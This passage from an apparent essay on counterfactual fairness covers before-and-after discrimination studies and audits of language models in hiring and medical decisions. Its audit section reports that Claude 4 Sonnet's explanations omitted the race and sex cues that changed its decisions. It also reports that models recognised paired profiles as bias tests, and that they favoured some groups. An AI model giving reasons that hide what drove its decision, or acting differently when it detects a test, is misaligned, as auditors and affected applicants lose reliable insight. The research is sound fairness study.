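An analyst who compares different people has to choose whom to compare, rather than which imagined world to use. Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that methods based on similar examples depend on the same vague idea of similarity. The pregnant applicant's employer may also have received applications from a man with no plans for leave and a man who was about to have an operation. The analyst still has to decide which of them is similar to her.

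### Keeping the attribute and changing the starting conditions

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) propose leaving the protected attribute unchanged and asking what would have had to be different about a person's starting conditions for the decision to go the other way. This is called a backtracking counterfactual, because it explains a different outcome by a different past. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example that, for Hillary Clinton to have been inaugurated in January 2017, earlier events such as voter turnout would have had to be different.

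The method keeps every equation in the causal model and changes the background factors. The analyst first infers the person's actual background factors from the record. The analyst then holds the protected attribute fixed, specifies which alternative background factors to consider and how much weight to give each, and finally keeps only the alternatives that lead to the other decision.

In an example from Bynum and colleagues, an employer offers a job to anyone who is in the majority group or has a qualification score above 0. Scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A minority candidate who scored −1 gets no offer. One of their settings draws alternative scores for this candidate from a bell curve centred on −1, again with a standard deviation of 1. About 16 percent of these alternatives are above 0 and would earn an offer. Those average about 0.5, which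 is 1.5 points higher than the candidate's actual score. A majority candidate who scored −1 gets an offer and would get one with any other score.

The analyst can see from these results that the rule is unfair, but only by comparing the two candidates, who are different people with the same record. Although the method imagines a change within each person, the analyst compares groups by comparing different people.

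One fairness criterion proposed by Bynum and colleagues requires that, for each possible decision, the alternatives that lead to it have the same distribution in every group. The analyst chooses which features to include in what Bynum and colleagues call the opportunity set. Suppose that in the admissions case this set contains only ability, which applicants can improve by preparing, and that ability averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If the analyst draws the alternatives from that distribution and the college requires a test score of 75, applicants need an ability of at least 85 in group 1 and 75 in group 0. The alternatives that lead to admission then average about 89 in group 1 and 81 in group 0, so Rule 1 fails the criterion, while Rule 2, with its 10 extra points, passes.

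If the opportunity set contains the test score instead, even a lottery fails, because bad schooling still lowers the scores and the admitted alternatives would average 60 in group 1 and 70 in group 0. Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in the law school data. When they included the entrance exam score in the opportunity set, none of their four predictors met a related criterion for individuals, not even the one that predicted at random or the one that satisfied counterfactual fairness in the usual sense. They conclude that the process that produced the unequal scores would have to change. They may well be right, but a criterion that no decision rule can meet doesn't help a college choose a rule.

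They also say that their method doesn't require modularity, since it never replaces an equation. But an analyst still has to hold race fixed while varying qualifications. If race consists partly of schooling, the analyst again has to decide which features belong to race and which can change.

For the pregnant applicant, the method would look for a record that would have got her the job as a woman. If the analyst treats the pregnancy and the leave as fixed, no such record exists, because the employer rejects everyone who will be away for six months. If the leave can change, she would have been hired without it. Neither result shows whether the employer would have hired her as a man.

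## Evidence from people whose attributes change

Some protected attributes can change during a person's life. Everyone ages, and some people become disabled, get pregnant, convert to another religion or change gender. An analyst can compare how others treated the same person before and after such a change. This resembles a within-person comparison that uses data instead of a causal model, but the person after the change is not the counterpart that a causal model describes.

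### How a before-and-after study works

Suppose a woman earns £40,000, loses much of her hearing, and earns £39,000 two years later. Over the same period, the pay of similar colleagues with good hearing rises by £3,000. Subtracting that rise from her own change of −£1,000 gives an estimated loss of £4,000.

In symbols, the pay of person i in year t is

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + δA_it + ε_it,

where α_i covers everything about the person that stays constant, λ_t covers whatever happens to everyone's pay that year, A_it is 1 if the person has the attribute and 0 if not, δ is the effect of the attribute, and ε_it is everything else. Subtracting the earlier year from the later one removes α_i, so the analyst doesn't have to measure the woman's talent or education. The colleagues supply the change in λ, so even this design needs some information from other people.

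The design assumes that nothing else that affects her pay changed. If she also moved to a quieter job that pays less, the £4,000 includes the effect of the move. It also assumes that the timing of her hearing loss was unrelated to how her pay would have changed without it. If she lost her hearing on extra shifts at a failing factory, her pay might have fallen even if her hearing had stayed the same.

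Age is hard to study this way because a worker who turns fifty has usually also gained a year of experience. People often choose when to change religion or have a child, and a woman may wait until after a promotion to become pregnant.

### Earnings before and after gender transition

In *Before and After*, Schilt and Wiswall (2008) imagined an experiment in which a random sample of adults wake up having changed gender overnight. Their skills and upbringing would be the same as the day before, so unmeasured differences in either could not explain a change in pay. Gender transition is the nearest real equivalent. Schilt and Wiswall distributed a survey at three American transgender conferences and online, and received 64 replies. They analysed the 43 from people who had paid work both before and after transitioning: 18 trans women, who had worked as men, and 25 trans men, who had worked as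 women.

The trans women's hourly earnings fell by 31 log points (about 27 percent), and the trans men's rose by 10 (roughly 10 percent). The fall is somewhat smaller than the "nearly 1/3" in the paper's abstract. The sample excludes people who had a job before their transition but were unemployed at the time of the study, so it misses some of the largest losses.

Later researchers used government records. Geijtenbeek and Plug (2015), in *Is There a Penalty for Becoming a Woman?*, followed 115 trans women and 73 trans men in the Netherlands who had jobs in both 2003 and 2012. Carpenter, Goodman and Lee (2024), in *Transgender Earnings Gaps in the United States*, identified more than 55,000 Americans who changed both their gender marker in social security records and their first name in tax records. Their before-and-after analysis includes only people who changed their name at 28 or older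 and no later than 2018, about a quarter of the trans women and an eighth of the trans men. It measures the change in their earnings from four years before the name change to four years after, then subtracts the change among cisgender people (those with no such change in their records) of the same age and sex at birth.

After transition, employers may see a trans woman both as a woman and as transgender. Let m be the gain from being a man and t the effect of being transgender, and suppose both are the same for everyone. Then

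change for trans women = t − m

change for trans men = t + m.

Half the sum of the two changes is t, and half the difference is m. The table gives all of these in log points.

| | Earnings measured | Trans women | Trans men | Gain from being a man (m) | Effect of being transgender (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schilt and Wiswall | Hourly | −31 | +10 | 21 | −11 |
| Geijtenbeek and Plug | Hourly | −12 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
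| Carpenter and colleagues | Annual, including people who earned nothing | −18 | −4 | 7 | −11 |

Separating m from t requires assuming that both are the same for everyone. Carpenter and colleagues show that their results also fit a labour market in which employers treat anyone who has ever been female like a woman. Trans men would then gain nothing from being men, the penalty for being transgender would be only 3.7 log points, and trans women would lose a male advantage of 14.2 log points instead of 7.1. A larger sample of the same kind couldn't show which account is right.

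The fall in trans women's earnings is still good evidence against the theory that women earn less only because of unmeasured differences in skill or upbringing. It is weaker evidence of how much employers discriminate against women, because other things changed too. In Schilt and Wiswall's survey, 56 percent of the trans men but only 17 percent of the trans women said they always passed as their gender, so some employers may have penalised an unusual appearance. Dutch trans women also worked about two hours less per week after transition. In the American data, about half of the trans women's loss came from people who stopped earning, and medical treatment may explain part of it.

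Schilt and Wiswall asked about people's last job before any procedures that colleagues would have noticed, while the two later studies date the change by an official record. Geijtenbeek and Plug estimate that Dutch employers could see the change 20 to 30 months before it reached the register, so they exclude the two years before registration from the comparison. Employers respond to what they perceive, and the person's own sense of their gender may not have changed. All three studies therefore come closest to measuring the effect of a change in perceived gender, together with whatever the person did differently afterwards.

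### Why the person afterwards is not the counterpart

Suppose the group 1 applicant with a test score of 70 could join group 0 at eighteen and retake the test. She would still score 70, because she would still have gone to the worse schools. A before-and-after study would therefore find that group membership has no effect on her score. The causal model gives an effect of 10 points because it changes her group before she goes to school.

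A trans woman who transitions at forty keeps the education, early jobs and promotions she got while others saw her as male. Schilt and Wiswall regard this as an advantage because it separates present treatment from past differences. But the fall in her earnings does not include any effect that growing up as a girl would have had on her schooling and early career. She also has a history of transition, which someone who had been female from birth would not have.

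People also choose when to transition. In Schilt and Wiswall's sample, trans women transitioned at about forty on average and trans men at about thirty. People who stayed in the same job had waited nearly seven years longer than those who took a new one. Schilt and Wiswall suspect that trans women delay transitioning to keep being paid as men. Anyone who never transitioned because they expected to lose too much would be missing from the data.

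In a 2026 presentation, *Dynamics in Employment and Earnings Before and After Transgender Transitioning*, de Weerd, Cawley and van Kippersluis identified 9,399 people in the Netherlands who had transitioned legally or medically between 2014 and 2022. Many of the changes in work and earnings began years before the date of legal transition. In one analysis, the researchers compared people who transitioned with people who would transition at least four years later. This comparison addresses the objection that people who transition differ from those who never do, but it doesn't account for people choosing when to transition.

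Earnings before transition may also be a poor baseline. *Transpersoner i Sverige* (von Essen, Moberg and Tilley, 2026) reports that trans people in Sweden seem to put off joining the labour market until they can live in their gender, perhaps because references in an old name are of little use. In Danish records, *Gender affirming treatment and employment rate* found that even before diagnosis, trans people's odds of having a job were about a third of the odds for comparable cisgender people. Carpenter and colleagues assume that a trans woman's earnings four years before her name change were what she would have earned as a cisgender man. They expect that this is not quite true and think the actual loss is probably larger.

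They also compared different people. Trans women earned 17.3 log points less than their cisgender brothers, close to the before-and-after estimate of 17.9. Trans men earned 1.7 log points more than their cisgender sisters, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring because the sibling comparison doesn't depend on when anyone transitioned. It does depend on siblings being alike in other ways that affect pay, and growing up transgender may have made their lives quite different.

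### When the record of someone's race changes

A person's recorded race can change without any decision by that person. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) used a national survey that followed the same people for two decades, with interviewers recording each person's race. According to a summary by the sociology website The Society Pages, the recorded race changed for 6 percent of people each year, and for 20 percent at least once. Their ancestry stayed the same, so the changes reflected how interviewers perceived them. People's descriptions of their own race changed in similar ways.

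In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, an economist's review of how researchers measure discrimination, Rose (2022) reports that the changes in how interviewers perceived people were associated with events such as losing a job, marrying or going to prison. Rose also notes that other sociologists object that most of the changes involve people from racially mixed families. If so, we learn less from them about everyone else, but interviewers still perceived these people differently at different times.

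These changes make a before-and-after study hard to interpret. Suppose an interviewer records a man as Black when he has a badly paid job and as white after he finds a better-paid one. Employers may have paid him more because they had begun to see him as white. But Saperstein and Penner's findings suggest that the better job may have led the interviewer to see him as white. In that case, an analyst who attributed his higher pay to the change in his recorded race would have mistaken an effect of the pay for its cause.

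Reclassification can also change the pay gap between groups even when nobody's pay changes. Suppose a survey records 100 people as Black and 100 as white. Twenty of the Black respondents and fifty of the white respondents earn $60,000, and everyone else earns $30,000. The averages are $36,000 and $45,000, a gap of $9,000. If interviewers later record ten of the Black respondents who earn $60,000 as white, the averages become about $33,300 and $46,400, and the gap grows to about $13,000.

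#### False records

An official may also record a race other than the one they perceive. Rose cites Luh's 2019 study of police misreporting drivers' race as a case of people manipulating records to avoid scrutiny. Such misreporting could hide discrimination from auditors, who often check what share of searches of each group find something illegal. A low share suggests that officers search that group on weaker evidence.

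| | Searches | Searches that found something | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic drivers, true record | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| White drivers, true record | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Hispanic drivers, after officers record 20 failed searches as searches of white drivers | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| White drivers, after the same change | 120 | 30 | 25% |

The false entries remove the whole gap. If an auditor finds one driver listed as Hispanic in one file and white in another, an officer may have falsified the record. Only the record changed, so the mismatch is not evidence of how police would have treated that driver as a white person.

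### Applicants who hide racial cues

Job applicants can change how employers perceive them without changing their own identity or history. Kang and colleagues (2016) studied applicants who "whiten" their résumés, for example by using a different first name or leaving out a Black student organisation. The researchers also sent employers invented résumés with and without such changes, and the whitened versions received more calls. Like the experiments with randomised names, this is evidence that employers respond to racial cues, and the study also shows that real applicants expect this and act on it.

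Randomisation is important here because real applicants choose when to hide a cue. If they do so mainly when they expect discrimination, their whitened résumés will go to the employers most likely to discriminate, and a simple comparison of their applications could make concealment look useless. Deleting a cue can also remove evidence of a qualification, such as the leadership experience an applicant gained by running a Black student organisation, so an experimenter has to replace it with something equally impressive.

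Names also vary in how strongly they suggest a race. Rose describes research on the names Bria and Tamika. Birth records show that about 80 percent of the girls given either name were Black. Nearly 90 percent of survey respondents associated Tamika with being Black, but fewer than 30 percent did so for Bria. Mothers of girls named Bria were nearly four times as likely to have some college education as mothers of girls named Tamika. Two applicants of the same recorded race might therefore face quite different amounts of discrimination.

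### What a gap measures when perceptions vary

Rose builds a model in which race depends on the observer. A decision-maker sees a person's features X, such as skin colour, clothes and criminal record, and forms an impression r(X) between 0 ("white") and 1 ("Black"). The decision can depend on both X and r(X), and Rose defines discrimination as dependence on r(X). This dependence is hard to isolate because the same feature can affect the decision both directly and through r(X). An employer may value high-status clothes for their own sake, but such clothes also make people more likely to see the wearer as white.

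Analysts usually measure a racial gap by controlling for as many features as they can. An employer may see less racial difference between a Black and a white worker who have the same degree, accent, address and job history. A gap that disappears after these controls could therefore mean either that employers don't discriminate or that the controls removed much of the difference in perceived race.

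Rose illustrates this with 1,905 Americans in their late twenties and early thirties. The data include their wages and recordings of their speech, which listeners had classified by race. Rose controls for sex, birth year, region, education and scores on an aptitude test.

| Difference between Black and white respondents | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 25 log points | 5 log points |
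| Share of listeners who thought the speaker was Black | 28 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Wage gap for every 10 points of difference in speech | 8.7 log points | 4.2 log points |

The controls reduce the wage gap by about 80 percent, but they also reduce the difference in speech by about 60 percent, so the wage gap per unit of difference in speech falls by only about half.

The last row would measure discrimination only if speech fully captured how employers perceive race and affected wages in no other way. Rose doesn't claim this, and when skin shade replaces speech, the controls hardly change the difference between the groups. The wage gap that remains after the controls is also too small to distinguish reliably from zero. But the calculation shows that adding controls can shrink the gap without making it a more accurate measure of discrimination.

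One solution Rose suggests is to decide in advance which features ought to matter and compare people only on those. A study of the Florida Highway Patrol compared drivers caught at the same speed and found that officers were less likely to reduce the penalty for minority drivers. This comparison assumes that the car and the driver's manner should make no difference, or that they are unrelated to perceived race. Someone who thinks officers may reward politeness would want to control for it, but would first have to find out whether officers recognise the same politeness in Black and white drivers.

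## Running an AI model again with the attribute changed

In the 2004 résumé experiment, no employer saw the same résumé under both names, but an auditor can run an AI model on the same résumé twice, changing only the name. The auditor starts a new session for each run, so that the first can't influence the second, and compares the two decisions. Holland's physicist assumed that a piece of equipment would respond today as it did yesterday, and that assumption is unusually safe for a program that hasn't changed between runs. The auditor can therefore observe both potential outcomes of the decision step.

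The auditor still has to choose what else in the file should change. Suppose the college uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to read its applications. The auditor could run the group 1 applicant's file again with a typical group 0 name and either her actual score of 70 or the 80 she would have scored in group 0. The model will produce a decision for either file, but its decisions can't show which file is the right counterpart. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Instability Floors* about their own test for medical models. Swapping a description of the patient shows whether a model responds to those words, whereas counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of the patient.

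### Why each file needs several runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can make different decisions on the same file. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 16 invented patient cases through a model ten times without changing anything, and the decisions differed in 8.7 percent of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2 percent for whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

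Suppose the college's model admits the applicant in 60 percent of runs under a group 0 name and 50 percent under a group 1 name. An auditor runs the model 1,000 times under each name and pairs the runs. The table shows the expected results for this model and for one that admits her in 50 percent of runs under either name.

| Result of a pair of runs | Chances of 60% and 50% | Chances of 50% and 50% |
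|---|---|---|
| Same decision under both names | 500 | 500 |
| Admitted only under the group 0 name | 300 | 250 |
| Admitted only under the group 1 name | 200 | 250 |

The decisions differ in half the pairs whether or not the name matters, so the number of changed decisions can't reveal the effect. The auditor has to count how many changes go in each direction. If p and q are the chances of admission under the two names, the expected share of changed decisions is

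p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The term in square brackets combines the rates at which the model's decision changes between runs with the same name. A real effect of the name adds only the square of its size, so a difference of 10 percentage points between names adds one percentage point to the share of changed decisions.

Detecting a difference of that size for a single applicant takes roughly 400 runs under each name. An auditor who wants only the average effect can take many different files and run each version once. Opposite effects on different files could then cancel out, as they did with the two biased admissions officers.

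Many auditors instead set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable word. This removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. For a model run on a company's servers, the answers still differed in 22 of 960 comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39 percent of the disagreement in their main model, but a college that runs each file only once would be auditing a procedure it doesn't use if it audited the majority vote.

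An auditor can also run both versions with the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Suppose the model admits the applicant whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below her chance of admission. If both runs use the same random number, the decisions differ only when that number falls between her two chances of admission, 0.5 and 0.6. This happens in 10 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent when each run draws its own number. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, paired their runs by seed. Pairing by seed makes a cross-world assumption, that the applicant's luck would have been the same under the other name. An auditor who reports the applicant's two chances of admission doesn't need this assumption, because they differ by 10 points whether or not the runs share a seed.

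### Four ways to change the file

Suppose the college's model follows Rule 1 and uses only the test score. The verdict then depends on which test the auditor runs.

| Test | What the auditor compares | Scores in the two files | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the name or pronoun | Her file under two names | 70 and 70 | Passes |
| State the attribute | Her file with an added line giving her group | 70 and 70 | Passes |
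| Rewrite associated details | Her file and the one she would have had in group 0 | 70 and 80 | Fails |
| Compare separate profiles | Her file and that of a group 0 applicant with an equal record | 70 and 70 | Passes |

The first three tests compare one person with a changed version of the same person, and the last compares different people. Swapping the name or stating the attribute changes only the information about the attribute in the model's input, so neither test can detect the 10 points the applicant lost before she applied.

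#### Swapping the name

The auditor chooses names strongly associated with each group, puts them on otherwise identical files and subtracts one group's admission rate from the other's. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. Using many names per group helps separate the effect of the group from the effect of any one name. The paper also gives men and women of the same race the same surname, so only the first name signals sex.

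A model may not connect a name with a race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to guess the race of users whose names are common among Black Americans. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 9 to 36 percent of prompts, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 5 to 11 percent. If swapping names doesn't change a model's output, the model may be fair, or it may not have connected the names with race.

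The rest of the file can also contradict the new name. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested models on Australian résumés without names and found that the models could still identify applicants' ethnic and cultural background. Changing the name may therefore leave other signals of the original group in place, though this result doesn't show that applicants' background affected any hiring decision.

#### Stating the attribute

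The auditor adds a line such as "The patient is a Black woman" and changes only that line between runs. Models rarely miss the stated attribute, and GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99 percent of the users described as Black. But few real applications contain such a line, and developers train models to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race, so the test may measure a model's most cautious behavior.

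In an audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews expected models to treat patients equally when the file stated their race and less equally when only a name suggested it. They found no reliable difference either way.

#### Rewriting the associated details

To rewrite the file, an auditor needs a causal model, or at least a view about which details depend on the attribute. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* quotes an example from Lily Hu. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there if the auditor corrects for that school's gap between Black and white students, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby if the auditor corrects for the national gap.

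The auditor can at least run all three versions of Greg through a model. If they all get the same decision, the auditor doesn't need to choose between them. If they don't, the auditor can report which assumption changes the decision.

Rewriting a question can also change more than the race the model perceives. Tonneau and colleagues translated users' questions into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed from the dialect that a user was Black, yet the translation changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. It seems to have responded to the grammar itself. Black users could still get worse advice as a result, and an auditor who changed only the name would miss this.

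#### Comparing separate profiles

An auditor can compare different applicants, either real people with similar records or invented profiles, instead of changing one applicant's attribute. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked models to rank sets of four invented applications of differing quality. Over many sets, names from each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position on the list. Differences in average rank therefore measured the effect of the names, although no single set could show it. This is Holland's statistical solution, and it can't establish what would have happened to any one applicant.

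The comparison also fails if the groups end up with different applications. In a side test of reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran at first found that applications with Black-associated names scored about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale. But those names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap fell to about 0.01 points.

An advantage of separate profiles is that they look less like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, hobby or neighbourhood, every model ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test about 89 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for sets of differing applications. The ties are weak evidence of fairness because the models had nothing else to rank the applications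 by, and an employer would hardly ever receive such a set.

### Which groups the models favour

In the largest of these hiring audits, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found a reversal between older and newer models. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level American jobs and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The applications in each pair differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.1 percentage points. The other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, while GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9.

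Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but their only older model is GPT-3.5, which may not be representative of its generation.

Their data also show how often changing the name changed the decision, which the 2004 experiment couldn't. GPT-3.5's decisions differed in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 percent. Of these, 953 favoured the white-associated name and 443 the Black-associated one, and the difference gives the 2.1-point gap. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black-associated names, changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. About 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black-associated name and 1,460 the white-associated one, so its average gap was only a fifth of the rate at which the name changed its decision.

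Race may not explain all of those changes. A model might also treat two white-associated names differently, and an auditor could measure this by swapping names within a group. But an applicant who lost an interview because of an irrelevant feature of her name has a reasonable complaint even if the average gap is zero.

Two other audits from 2026 found no reliable gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They planned 36 comparisons between racial groups and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models invited 56 percent of applicants, and the gap in invitations between Black- and white-associated names was 0.2 percentage points. Black-associated names got ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point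 scale, but this difference was also not significant after the correction.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with more than one setting, on 56 descriptions of patients in pain. None of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after a similar correction, and differences in the models' ratings of pain severity were all within one point on a ten-point scale. Their evidence on strong painkillers is weaker, because in the first part of the study, which used four models and six cases, they couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

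### When the format changes the verdict

A model can pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and told the models not to discriminate. The interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. They then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 6 and 9 points. These figures are averages over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, and some combinations of model, details and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. All the gaps favoured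 Black candidates, and similar but usually smaller gaps favoured women.

The effects of other changes were hard to predict. Asking GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap, but adding an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description determined the direction of the gap, but deleting the phrases made little difference.

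The models' explanations didn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned those attributes. An auditor who read only one version of each file would have seen plausible reasons for every decision, so the paired runs were needed to detect the problem.

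These results limit what the later null results can show. Vohra and Ravikiran used short instructions with no company details, and the models in the 2025 study also passed that kind of test. The models Vohra and Ravikiran audited are newer and may do better with realistic instructions, but the audit didn't test that.

The measured effect of race also depends on how the auditor signals it. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, signalling race by name, by dialect, by an explicit statement or by a previous conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one signal showed an advantage for Black users and another showed an advantage for white users. In 32 percent of cases, an auditor who used only one signal would have found a gap in a different direction from the one most signals showed. The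 effect of race on these models therefore has no single value, although many of the gaps were small. With millions of requests, even a tiny gap can be statistically clear, so a reversal doesn't always mean a large change in treatment.

Whether a model rates applicants one at a time or ranks them together doesn't always matter as much as people expect. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their study to follow up an earlier one by Lukk on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants in individual ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. They found no such reversal in hiring, lending or emergency care. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported, but their results for lending and emergency care weren't precise enough to do so. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race they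 measured.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to change how the model represents its input by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their method has four steps.

1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations differ between the groups.
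3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a new file, move its activations, v, to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the file's position along the direction. If the groups' average positions are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, and a file at 5 moves to 4. Every file ends up at the same position, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers repeated the steps for sex and made the edits throughout the model.

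In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so a college that uses a model through a company's website couldn't do it.

The edit also helps to show whether models are responding to race or to something else that differs along with it, which is hard to settle by rewriting files. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left names out and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The colleges' differing prestige could have explained the gap, but the edit, which the researchers had built from unrelated texts, greatly reduced it. That is good evidence that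 the models were responding to race, or to something closely associated with it in those texts.

The method gives neither group an advantage based on race, but it doesn't restore anything a person lost earlier, so the group 1 applicant would still have a score of 70. The method would also interfere with Rule 2, because a model without information about her group can't determine whether to add 10 points. The car insurer's model needed drivers' race as an input for the same reason.

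### What Anthropic tests before release

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about short scenes to test whether a model relies on stereotypes when the scene doesn't contain the answer. A college can't infer from these tests how the model would treat the same applicant under another name.

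The cards also summarise results by comparison with earlier models. In its card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic describes the model's performance on bias and several other safety topics as comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that bias hasn't become much worse, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. An employer would still need to test the model with its own instructions, given how much company details changed the results in the 2025 hiring study.

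### Edited photographs

An auditor who edits photographs must decide which parts of a face belong to the attribute. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in two standard photograph collections, CelebA and LFW. They made 1,352 edited pictures. Five people checked whether features such as facial hair, jawline and brow had changed correctly while the rest of the face stayed the same, and the researchers kept 374 pictures. Five other people then judged that the apparent sex had changed in at least 96 percent of these.

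The researchers trained programs to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. One method trained a program to respond the same way to a photograph and its edited version. They measured how often changing a person's apparent sex changed the program's answer, and how differently the program treated men and women overall. The second measure compares men and women with the same true label, such as the share of blond men and the share of blond women that the program labels blond.

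| Photographs and training method | Answers that changed with apparent sex | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| CelebA, trained for consistency | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
| LFW, ordinary training | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| LFW, trained for consistency | 9.2% | 8.7 points |

Consistency training made the answers depend less on the edited features, but the gap between the sexes grew slightly. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlates with sex but was not edited. A program that learns to ignore jawlines and beards may rely more on hair length. When the researchers edited hair length in CelebA, the program trained for consistency changed its answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the ordinary one. The same problem arose with northerners in the admissions case, where a counterfactually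 fair rule could still favour group 0.

They reduced both problems by training a new program to imitate the ordinary program's average response to each photograph and its edited version. On CelebA, the new program's answers changed 4.4 percent of the time when the person's apparent sex was changed, and the gap fell to 13.2 points. Accuracy also fell, from 95.5 to 93.1 percent.

The explanation depends on treating hair length as unaffected by sex. This is reasonable if "sex" means the shape of a face. But if "sex" includes the norms that lead many women to grow their hair, the man in the edited photograph should usually have shorter hair than the woman in the original, and a program that relied on hair length would also fail the consistency test. Jung and colleagues didn't apply their own boundary strictly. The editing program tended to remove make-up when making a woman look like a man, and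 they told their checkers to accept this even though make-up isn't a sex characteristic.

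## Whom discrimination law compares

Judges, unlike auditors, must use the comparison that the law prescribes. In American, British and EU law, a claim of direct or intentional discrimination concerns how a decision-maker would have treated the claimant without the protected attribute. The evidence is usually how the same decision-maker treated someone else. Courts therefore use both comparisons, often in the same case.

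### The but-for test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts usually read "because of" as a but-for test of whether the employer would have treated this person differently without the attribute.

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer deducted almost 15 percent more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled for the women, since each would have paid less but for her sex. The employer argued that it was distinguishing by longevity, not sex. In causal-model terms, it wanted life expectancy to change along with sex. The Court replied that many women don't outlive the average man, and that a true generalisation about a class doesn't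 justify treating an individual as if it applied to her.

That reasoning also counts against Rule 2, under which a college adds 10 points to the score of everyone in group 1, unless bad schooling lowered every member's score by 10 points.

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court stated the test in a form that lawyers often quote. The question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had remained the same". Read literally, this keeps the group 1 applicant's score at 70, so Rule 1, which uses only the score, passes. The court also held that a dismissed worker doesn't have to show that someone of another race replaced her. Such a replacement may support an inference of discrimination, but it isn't sufficient on its own.

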